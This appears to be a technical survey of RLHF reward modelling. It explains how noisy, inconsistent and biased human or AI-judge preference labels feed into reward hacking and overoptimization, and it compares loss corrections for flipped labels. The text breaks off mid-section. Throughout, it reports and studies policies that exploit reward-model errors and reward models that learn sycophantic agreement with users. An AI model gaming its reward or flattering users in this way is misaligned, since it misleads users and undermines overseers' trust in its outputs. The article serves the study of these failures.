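# Noisy and biased human feedback as a cause of reward hacking, and reward-learning methods built to resist it

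## How human comparisons are turned into a reward, and how a reward gets exploited

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. A rater, either a person or, more recently, an AI judge, compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices to give any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model itself, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores. RLHF was central to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and has since become a standard stage in building chat assistants.

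The reward model's score is only an estimate, based on a limited number of comparisons, some of them wrong. Training searches for answers that score high, whatever the reason. Some of these answers are good, but others score high only because the reward model is mistaken about them. Researchers call the exploitation of such mistakes reward hacking, and they disagree about where the mistakes mostly come from. Some blame labels that raters got wrong, while others blame biases that most raters share, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Still others blame trusting a single fitted model too far from its data, or treating honest disagreement between raters as error.

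### From a choice to a score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the pipeline its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They worked with simulated robots and Atari games, where they asked people to choose between pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward function to those choices and trained an agent to maximize it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the same method in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train language models to summarize Reddit posts.

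*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example of a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbots. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The rater chose the second. The resulting record contains only the prompt x, the chosen answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻. It does not include how much better the chosen answer was, or whether the rater liked it for the correct name, the caution or the length.

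To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ chosen over y₂) = e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

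Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Two equally good answers each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. In the same way, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The reward model is usually a copy of a language model whose last layer now outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average over the dataset of

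loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Suppose the reward model starts by scoring both South Africa answers equally, which gives a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Once training has put the Ramaphosa answer 2 points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13. If the rater had clicked the Zuma answer by mistake, the loss at the same 2-point lead would be 2.13, and training on that label would move the scores in the wrong direction. The slope of the loss at that point is about seven times as steep for the wrong label as for the right one. Under this loss, labels have the most influence on training when they most contradict what the reward model has already learned, as mistakes in easy comparisons do.

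Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves their differences unchanged, so scores of 3 and 1 fit the comparisons as well as 103 and 101. This doesn't matter for ranking answers to one prompt, but raw scores can't be compared across prompts unless someone sets a common zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The ambiguity causes more trouble when developers combine several reward models, because each has its own arbitrary constants. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small term to the loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

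### From a score to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the language model alone. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n answers from it and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means a stronger search, and the usual gauge of how far the search has moved the output is the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀ to the new policy π:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over answers drawn from π, of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

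It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favors answers that π₀ would rarely give. For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms, so that best-of-16 comes to 1.8 and best-of-1,000 to 5.9. For years papers treated this as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal chance, where 1 has the higher reward. However many samples one draws, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit. It is accurate when the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice among the n draws. That condition is reasonable for long free-form text at moderate n and poor for a question with a one-word answer.

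Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The objective is to maximize

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the price of moving away from the starting policy. In practice Stiennon and colleagues subtracted β log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] from the score of each summary and maximized the result with PPO, an algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. They gave two reasons for the penalty: it preserves variety in the output, and it stops the policy from wandering off to text unlike anything the reward model saw in training. The objective has an exact solution,

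π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. If the starting policy gave the two South Africa answers equally often and their scores differ by 2, a β of 1 makes the higher-scoring answer 7 times as likely as the other, and a β of 0.5 makes it 55 times as likely. The arithmetic is the same whether the 2 points reflect quality or a mistake of the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues make this point about the penalty in general: it limits how far the policy moves, but it does nothing to correct the errors in the reward.

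Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the exact solution around to express the reward through the policy: r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is one of those constants that comparisons cannot detect, and it cancels. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

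loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ),

which developers can minimize directly on the preference data, with no sampling from the policy along the way. A wrong label now acts on the policy itself. Nor does dropping the reward model remove the danger of optimizing too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality for methods of this family, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for true quality.

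### Overoptimization

Reward hacking means raising the learned score by exploiting its errors, without making answers better. Overoptimization is the stage at which the learned score still rises while true quality falls. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably, but reward hacking can begin before overoptimization, while the policy's answers are still improving overall. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical course in which true performance improves at first and then often regresses.

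Stiennon and colleagues saw this with human raters in 2020. They trained several summarizers against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked people to compare their summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

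Mapping that curve in detail would have taken a very large number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a simulation that later researchers have copied many times. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, as the truth. They used it in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimized a GPT-3-type policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and tracked the gold score during optimization.

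With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. The term with a describes the early gain, and the term with b describes the later damage. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it at n = 60,000, which is better evidence than fitting a curve to known results.

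Scores for single prompts are more erratic than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose again to 0.55.

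Larger proxy reward models and more data delayed the decline in gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though this result may depend on the experiment's settings. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

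The gold model always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no errors or disagreements. Overoptimization appeared anyway, which shows that it does not require label noise. Noise could still make it worse, and Coste and colleagues later reran the setup with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong.

What caused the fall, if the labels were clean? Gao and colleagues began with the simplest candidate, a proxy score equal to the true reward X plus independent noise Z. When both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected true reward of an answer with proxy score c is

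c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

This is less than c, so the proxy overstates the gain, but the gain always rises with c. Noise of this kind can waste effort, but it cannot by itself make quality decline. They attributed the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better within that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where extra length helps.

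The experiment dates from the GPT-3 era, but its main pattern has held up. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M, which the 2022 curves had left unclear. It used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For a simplified model of the problem, the paper proved that the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The measured peaks fitted the predicted √log M closely with noiseless labels, and a little less closely with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model. This suggests that ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL.

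### Three kinds of label error

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters sometimes pick the worse answer, most often when the two are close in quality, and fitting the model accounts for this randomness. Problems arise when labeling errors don't match this assumption, and much of the later argument depends on how they differ from it.

A random flip is a label recorded the wrong way round with a fixed probability, regardless of the answers being compared. For example, a rater who means to choose the Ramaphosa answer might hit the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such slips by assuming that a rater responds at random 10% of the time. Half of those random responses are right by luck, so the assumed chance of a correct choice levels off at 95%, even when one answer is far better. Under the Bradley–Terry model alone, it would approach 100%. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that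 tests learning methods on simulated raters, also has separate settings for Bradley–Terry randomness and flips. Flips at a constant rate below one half shrink the apparent gap between answers, but the better answer still wins more often than it loses.

Comparison-dependent noise is error whose rate varies with the prompt and the answers. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two pairs. In one, the user asks to move a meeting to 10 AM and one reply says 2 PM, which nearly every rater will catch. In the other, one reply offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and raters split according to what they value. *CleanRM* assumes that the practical reply is truly better and counts the other choice as an error, but a rater who wanted sympathy could fairly object. (The paper's method uses ratings of single answers, such as likes, with a separate error rate for each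 answer, but the idea carries over to pairs.) Bradley–Terry randomness also varies from pair to pair, but only with the reward gap. The rate of comparison-dependent noise can depend on anything about the prompt and the answers, so a much worse answer may still fool most raters if its flaw is hard to see.

Raters share a bias when most of them lean in the same direction. Suppose the user had written, "Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa, isn't he?" Many raters may prefer a reply that agrees over one that corrects the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how such a preference passes into the learned reward. In the simplest version, raters choose as if the reward were r(x, y) + b for answers that agree with the user and r(x, y) for those that do not. The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly well, but the reward it recovers includes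 the bonus b. Adding raters or comparisons only makes the estimate of b more precise.

The 2022 gold-model design cannot show this problem because it defines the simulated rater's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues named the gap between labels and what people intend as the main limitation of their work. Ordinary checks can miss the problem too. If a developer tests the reward model on held-out comparisons from the same raters, those comparisons carry the same bias, so a reward model that has learned the bias will score higher.

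## How much error and bias preference data contain

Preference datasets don't include correct answers to compare the labels against, so researchers can't count the wrong labels directly. Instead, they check whether raters agree with each other, whether raters repeat their own choices later, and whether a model trained on the labels can predict them. These checks detect inconsistency, but a bias that most raters share produces consistent labels, so finding it takes other experiments.

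### Agreement between raters

In early RLHF projects, two people comparing the same two answers typically agreed 60–75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Stiennon and colleagues measured 72% agreement among their labelers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% among the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3% in a second group hired without a screening test. Agreement was lower for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which many later studies reuse. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the dataset's crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. Anthropic had evaluated these workers mainly on their conversations with the model, not on their judgments of its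 answers.

Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, so part of the disagreement over the overall preference was probably about how to weigh the two.

None of these figures is an error rate. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each rater independently misses it with probability e. Two raters then agree with probability

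(1 − e)² + e²,

so 63% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 25%, and 72% to about 17%. Real raters break these assumptions in both directions. Two raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly agree only 61% of the time when the reward gap is 1, and the usual loss already allows for that randomness. Agreement can also hide error. If 90% of raters fall for the same false answer, two of them will agree 82% of the time, and nine labels in ten will be wrong.

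Much of the disagreement comes from hard comparisons. The researchers on Stiennon's team agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries and about 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that rise may be conformity, but it suggests that careful people can settle most such cases. Taking the majority of three labels raised the labelers' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% expected if the labelers' errors were independent. But dropping the less confident labels made the reward model less accurate, so even doubtful labels carried some information. Dropping the workers who agreed least did not help either.

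Open-ended chat leaves more room for taste than summarizing does. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two chat datasets in which several raters compared each pair of answers. Setting aside pairs on which everyone was nearly indifferent, they found that raters preferred opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They sorted a sample of these disagreements by hand. Errors in an answer, which one rater may have missed or forgiven, contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Differences over the right level of detail were more common in both datasets.

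People also sometimes change their answer when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. They chose the same answer again 74% of the time when they had first marked it "much better", and 59% of the time when they had marked it "slightly better". The sample is small, and the pairs are unusual because each compared an answer that drew on the user's personal history with one that did not. If 68% is typical, though, this inconsistency could explain most of the disagreement between two people.

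Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels reflect no preference at all. In the PRISM dataset, people score single answers on a 100-point scale, and some scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 20% of these repeats, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One rater scored a "Hello" and the chatbot's routine greeting in reply three times, giving 10, 50 and 100.

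Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters were more lenient in PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is. The more inconsistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average, and dropping highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A rater who scores nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the link between inconsistency and leniency. Whatever the cause, inconsistency that is correlated with leniency does not average out as random flips do.

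### Noise estimates for public datasets

The most recent estimates for whole datasets come from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*.

| Dataset | Who made the labels | Samples | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
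| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |

They obtained these figures with Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding mislabeled data. Cleanlab takes a classifier's predictions for examples outside its training set and flags an example when the classifier confidently predicts a label other than the recorded one. The noise estimate is the fraction of samples flagged. The 39% estimate for HH-RLHF is therefore the share of choices that conflict with patterns a classifier found in the labels themselves, not the share that people judged wrong after rereading the answers.

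The method also takes one prompt with one answer as a sample, rather than a comparison between two answers. That suits HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, whose answers were rated individually. HH-RLHF and SHP record which answer won, so an answer presumably counts as good if it won and bad if it lost. This can create apparent errors where the rater made none. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, print an HH-RLHF pair in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen reply asks what kind of running interests the user, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user is looking for. A classifier that scores the two as equally good will contradict one of the labels. A classifier that had learned nothing would contradict about half the labels in a balanced dataset, close to the figure for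 SHP. The wide gap between the top two datasets in the table and the other three may therefore come as much from the kind of label as from how careful the raters were.

Wang and colleagues made an earlier estimate for HH-RLHF from the comparisons themselves. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and, for each pair, averaged the models' score gaps between the chosen and rejected answers. In about 25% of the training pairs, the rejected answer still scored higher on average after the models had trained on that pair's label. In one such pair, the rater had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice on how to study for a test.

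As a check, they had GPT-4 relabel the validation set and treated its labels as correct. The original labels matched GPT-4's for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest score gaps, 54.4% of the pairs with gaps nearest zero, and 16.4% of the pairs with the most negative gaps. This is better evidence than a classifier's flags alone, but the ten models all learned from the same labels, and GPT-4 may share some of their preferences.

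The 25% figure also matches the error rate implied by 63% agreement if errors are independent. About 25% is a reasonable working estimate of the share of HH-RLHF labels that go against the prevailing pattern. It is unknown how many of those labels are mistakes and how many reflect minority tastes.

### Leanings that raters share

To find leanings that annotators share, researchers test which features of an answer predict that people will choose it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They then used a Bayesian logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance of being chosen, with the others held fixed. The features predicted 71.3%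 of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also raised the probability of being chosen, though no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

Users are often right, so a preference for agreement is not always a fault. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 266 misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected and explained it. The endorsing answers were unusually persuasive because each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples. People tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, and they had no internet access, so the experiment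 is better evidence that well-written falsehoods can fool people than that people like being flattered.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from rival models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries.

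The averages combine very different results. For claims about moral or personal matters that the grader judged invalid, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. For valid factual claims in HH-RLHF, it was 14.5 points. So people lean toward agreement in some datasets, but much of that leaning appears where agreement is appropriate, and it depends on who is choosing and what they are asked to judge. Even a modest or justified leaning can cause trouble later. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on many valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general.

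Raters seem to miss more factual errors when an answer sounds assertive. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models answer assertively, cautiously or without any style instruction, and hid the instructions from the raters. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up, marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 answers themselves. Crowdworkers reported errors in 2.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers reported them in 24.6%. The figures were 4.3% and 20.3% for answers without a style instruction, and 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious answers.

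Each error rate the researchers measured rests on roughly 60 answers or fewer, and they knew the hypothesis, so it is uncertain how much the true error rate differed between styles. It is much clearer that crowdworkers missed most of the errors, especially in assertive answers. In the same experiments, assertiveness and overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues caution that better answers may also sound more assertive.

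Working conditions might also bias raters in a shared direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional validation. The paper presents a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for an audit, but no data from raters, and its numbers are illustrative. In one example, a fifth of the labels come from stressed raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. This raises the overall chance of choosing that answer from 50% to 53% and adds 0.12 to the learned reward gap. The evidence that annotators work under strain comes mainly from content moderation. The most direct test would measure whether preferences drift as raters see more distressing material, but it needs records that only the companies hold.

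### Labels from AI judges

In many newer datasets a language model makes the judgments, as GPT-4 did when it rated the answers in UltraFeedback. AI judges are more consistent than people. In *TaP* (2025), different language models agreed on over 90% of 300 sampled comparisons, while people agreed on nearly 80%. This consistency may explain why Cleanlab flagged so little of UltraFeedback, since consistent labels are easy to predict even when they are wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that GPT-4's ratings in that dataset often disagreed with a specialized reward model's scores, though those scores could be the wrong ones.

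*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews work showing that AI judges can favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, its length, its sentiment, its apparent popularity or the fact that they wrote it. Developers can reduce position bias by asking the judge twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, but this doesn't remove the other biases. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text and found them more vulnerable to wordier versions of the same answer than to a change of order.

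Judges also differ in their biases. Most models in *Judging the Judges* (2026) preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones, so the choice of judge can determine whether a dataset favors long or short answers. Self-preference is harder to measure. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that a judge may rate its own text higher simply because the text is better.

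The most direct test of a judge is to compare its choices with those of the people it stands in for. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared answers to their own past questions. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalized answer in 38.7% of cases and the plain one in 41.9%. AI judges given the same personal information chose the personalized answer substantially more often than the participants. On the clear-cut comparisons, a language model judge predicted the participant's choice 59.6% of the time, little better than always guessing the more common choice.

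Developers can also introduce bias through the instructions they give a judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges grade answers for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, then trained a small Llama model on the grades. After 1,000 steps, models agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judges' instructions emphasized these qualities than when the instructions played them down. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen qualities increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment therefore shows that a judge's instructions can introduce this bias, but doesn't show that they commonly do.

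### Four diagnoses

Researchers draw four diagnoses from this evidence. If the labels are corrupted, there is a true preference behind them, and training should correct for the labels that don't match it. If the raters share a bias, high agreement between them doesn't show that the labels are right. If developers overtrust the reward model, even error-free labels would not solve the problem. If the disagreement is real and informative, minority choices are evidence of what some people want, and discarding them as errors loses that evidence. All four diagnoses can hold for the same dataset, but a remedy for one problem may make another worse. For example, flipping every label that contradicts the prevailing pattern would correct some mistakes but strengthen any bias that most raters share.

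## The case for correcting the loss for random label flips

If corrupted labels are the main problem, the task is to recover the true preferences from data in which each label has flipped with some probability ε. Statisticians can't tell which labels flipped, but if they know ε, they can change the training loss so that the errors cancel on average. They don't need to collect new labels or recheck the old ones.

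The idea comes from research on classification. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed how to train a two-class classifier on labels that flip at known rates. A reward model is also a two-class classifier, since it predicts which of two answers a rater chose. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applied the method to preference data.

### What flips do to a choice probability

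Let P be the probability that an attentive rater chooses answer y₁ over y₂. Under the Bradley–Terry model, P already includes a rater's ordinary wavering between close answers. If labels then flip with probability ε, y₁ wins in the data with probability

(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = (1 − 2ε)P + ε.

Random flips preserve the order of the answers when ε is below one half, because 1 − 2ε is then positive, but they shrink the reward gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the inferred gap between two answers is the log-odds of one beating the other, log [P/(1 − P)], and flips confine the winning probability P to the range from ε to 1 − ε. At ε = 0.25, even a far better answer wins at most 75% of the time, so the inferred gap cannot exceed ln 3, about 1.10. True gaps of 1, 2 and 4 are inferred as 0.47, 0.80 and 1.05.

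Large gaps shrink the most, so the apparent gaps no longer add up. Suppose answer A is 2 points better than B, and B is 2 points better than C. With the flipped choices, each of those gaps appears to be 0.80, but the gap between A and C appears to be 1.05 instead of 1.60. No set of scores fits all three gaps, so the reward model learns a compromise that depends on which pairs raters happened to compare. If every gap shrank by the same factor, a developer could compensate by lowering β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, but uneven shrinkage has no such simple fix.

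Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that a single flip rate can also cover lopsided errors, such as those of raters who favor whichever answer appears first. If labels flip at one rate when the first answer is better and at another when the second is, shuffling the order of the answers merges the two rates into one average. This works for a bias toward a position, but not for the example they give, a rater who favors GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. GPT-4's style is still present after shuffling, so a reward model can still learn to reward it.

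### A loss that averages out the flips

Let the margin m be the score of the answer recorded as chosen minus the score of the other, and let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the ordinary loss. Chowdhury and colleagues want a corrected loss c that equals, on average over the flips, the loss a clean label would have given. For pairs with true margins of m and −m, that means

(1 − ε)·c(m) + ε·c(−m) = ℓ(m)

(1 − ε)·c(−m) + ε·c(m) = ℓ(−m)

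Solving the two equations gives

c(m) = [(1 − ε)·ℓ(m) − ε·ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss subtracts a share of the loss that the opposite label would give. The method is called robust DPO when DPO's margin replaces m. The same formula works for a separate reward model.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model scores the better answer 2 points higher. A clean label would give a loss of 0.127, and the opposite label would give 2.127. The corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.127 − 0.2 × 2.127)/0.6 = −0.540 if the label is right, and (0.8 × 2.127 − 0.2 × 0.127)/0.6 = 2.794 if it was flipped. Four labels in five are right, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.540) + 0.2 × 2.794 = 0.127, the same as for clean data.

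Under the ordinary loss, each label pulls on the margin m with strength σ(−m), the size of the loss's slope. Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to this strength for every label, including flipped ones. In the example, this adds one third, which raises the pull of a correct label from 0.12 to 0.45 and that of a flipped label from 0.88 to 1.21. Correct labels are four times as common, so the average pull is 0.12 in the right direction, the same as with clean labels.

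The stronger pulls make the result more sensitive to which labels happen to flip. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the trained policy falls short of the best policy's true reward by at most an amount of order

[1/(1 − 2ε)] · √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Matching the accuracy of clean data therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. The proof assumes a known flip rate that is the same for all pairs, bounded parameters, a policy whose scores are linear in fixed features, and a starting policy that covers those features well. For neural networks, their bound on the error in the parameters contains a further term that more data does not remove.

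In their cleanest test, GPT-2 Large continued the openings of IMDb movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for more positive text. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward and flipped labels with probability 0.4. After 1,000 training steps, the mean reward was 0.88 for DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. With a separate reward model and PPO, the correction raised the mean reward from 0.78 to 0.94. These conditions match the theory almost perfectly, because the researchers flipped the labels themselves at a single known rate.

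The true flip rate in HH-RLHF is unknown. Of the assumed rates tested, from 0.1 to 0.4, robust DPO worked best with 0.1. With Llama 2 7B, it raised the win rate against the dataset's chosen answers by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for DPO. An assumed flip rate of 0.1 doesn't conflict with the estimate that roughly 25% of HH-RLHF labels go against the prevailing pattern, because the Bradley–Terry model already allows for some of those labels.

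One weakness of robust DPO is that the corrected loss has no lower bound. As the margin grows, ℓ(m) approaches zero while the subtracted term keeps growing, so at ε = 0.2 the loss falls roughly as −m/3. A model flexible enough to memorize its training labels can keep lowering the loss by widening every recorded margin, including those of flipped labels. The averaging argument doesn't apply to such a model because it holds for scores that don't depend on which labels were flipped.

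The other weakness is that the correction needs an accurate flip rate, ε. Suppose labels flip at a rate of 0.2 and a developer assumes 0.3. An answer that attentive raters would choose more than 83% of the time then wins more than 70% of the recorded comparisons, but a flip rate of 0.3 allows at most 70%. For such pairs, the loss has no minimum even with unlimited data. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation.

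Putting the flips into the probability model avoids the missing lower bound. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with their allowance for random responses. The loss is then

−log [(1 − ε)·σ(m) + ε·σ(−m)],

which can never fall below zero. Chowdhury and colleagues object that its average over flips differs from the clean loss. But training depends on where the minimum lies, and with the right ε and unlimited data this loss has its minimum at the true reward gaps. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, prove a version of this result for known rates that vary from pair to pair.

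### Label smoothing

In a 2023 note, Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO, which applies an older technique called label smoothing. Its loss is

(1 − ε)·ℓ(m) + ε·ℓ(−m).

Apart from scaling, the label-smoothed loss differs from the robust loss only in a plus sign, but its effect is nearly the opposite. The loss for a single label is lowest at a finite margin of log [(1 − ε)/ε], or 1.39 at ε = 0.2. Past that point the loss rises, which pushes the margin back, so memorizing labels with ever larger margins doesn't reduce the loss.

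Label smoothing guards against overfitting, but it repeats the effect of the flips instead of undoing them. If an answer wins with probability q in the recorded labels, the best fit under smoothing is (1 − 2ε)q + ε, which is the same formula that describes the flips. After 20% of labels flip, a true reward gap of 2 appears as 0.99, and smoothing with ε = 0.2 shrinks it further to 0.56. Smoothing preserves the order of the answers, so it can still help where overfitting is the larger problem.

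The evidence for smoothing is mixed. In the movie-review test, it raised the mean reward from 0.78 to 0.87 with a separate reward model but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.83 with DPO. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a much larger drop when they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels altered. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. DPO won 82.7% of the comparisons and conservative DPO won 58.9%.

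### Losses that limit the pull of a single label

Some losses tolerate flips without anyone having to know ε. Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses, for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals the same constant K at every margin. An example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^m), where K is 1. When labels flip at rate ε, the average loss becomes

(1 − ε)·ℓ(m) + ε·[K − ℓ(m)] = (1 − 2ε)·ℓ(m) + εK.

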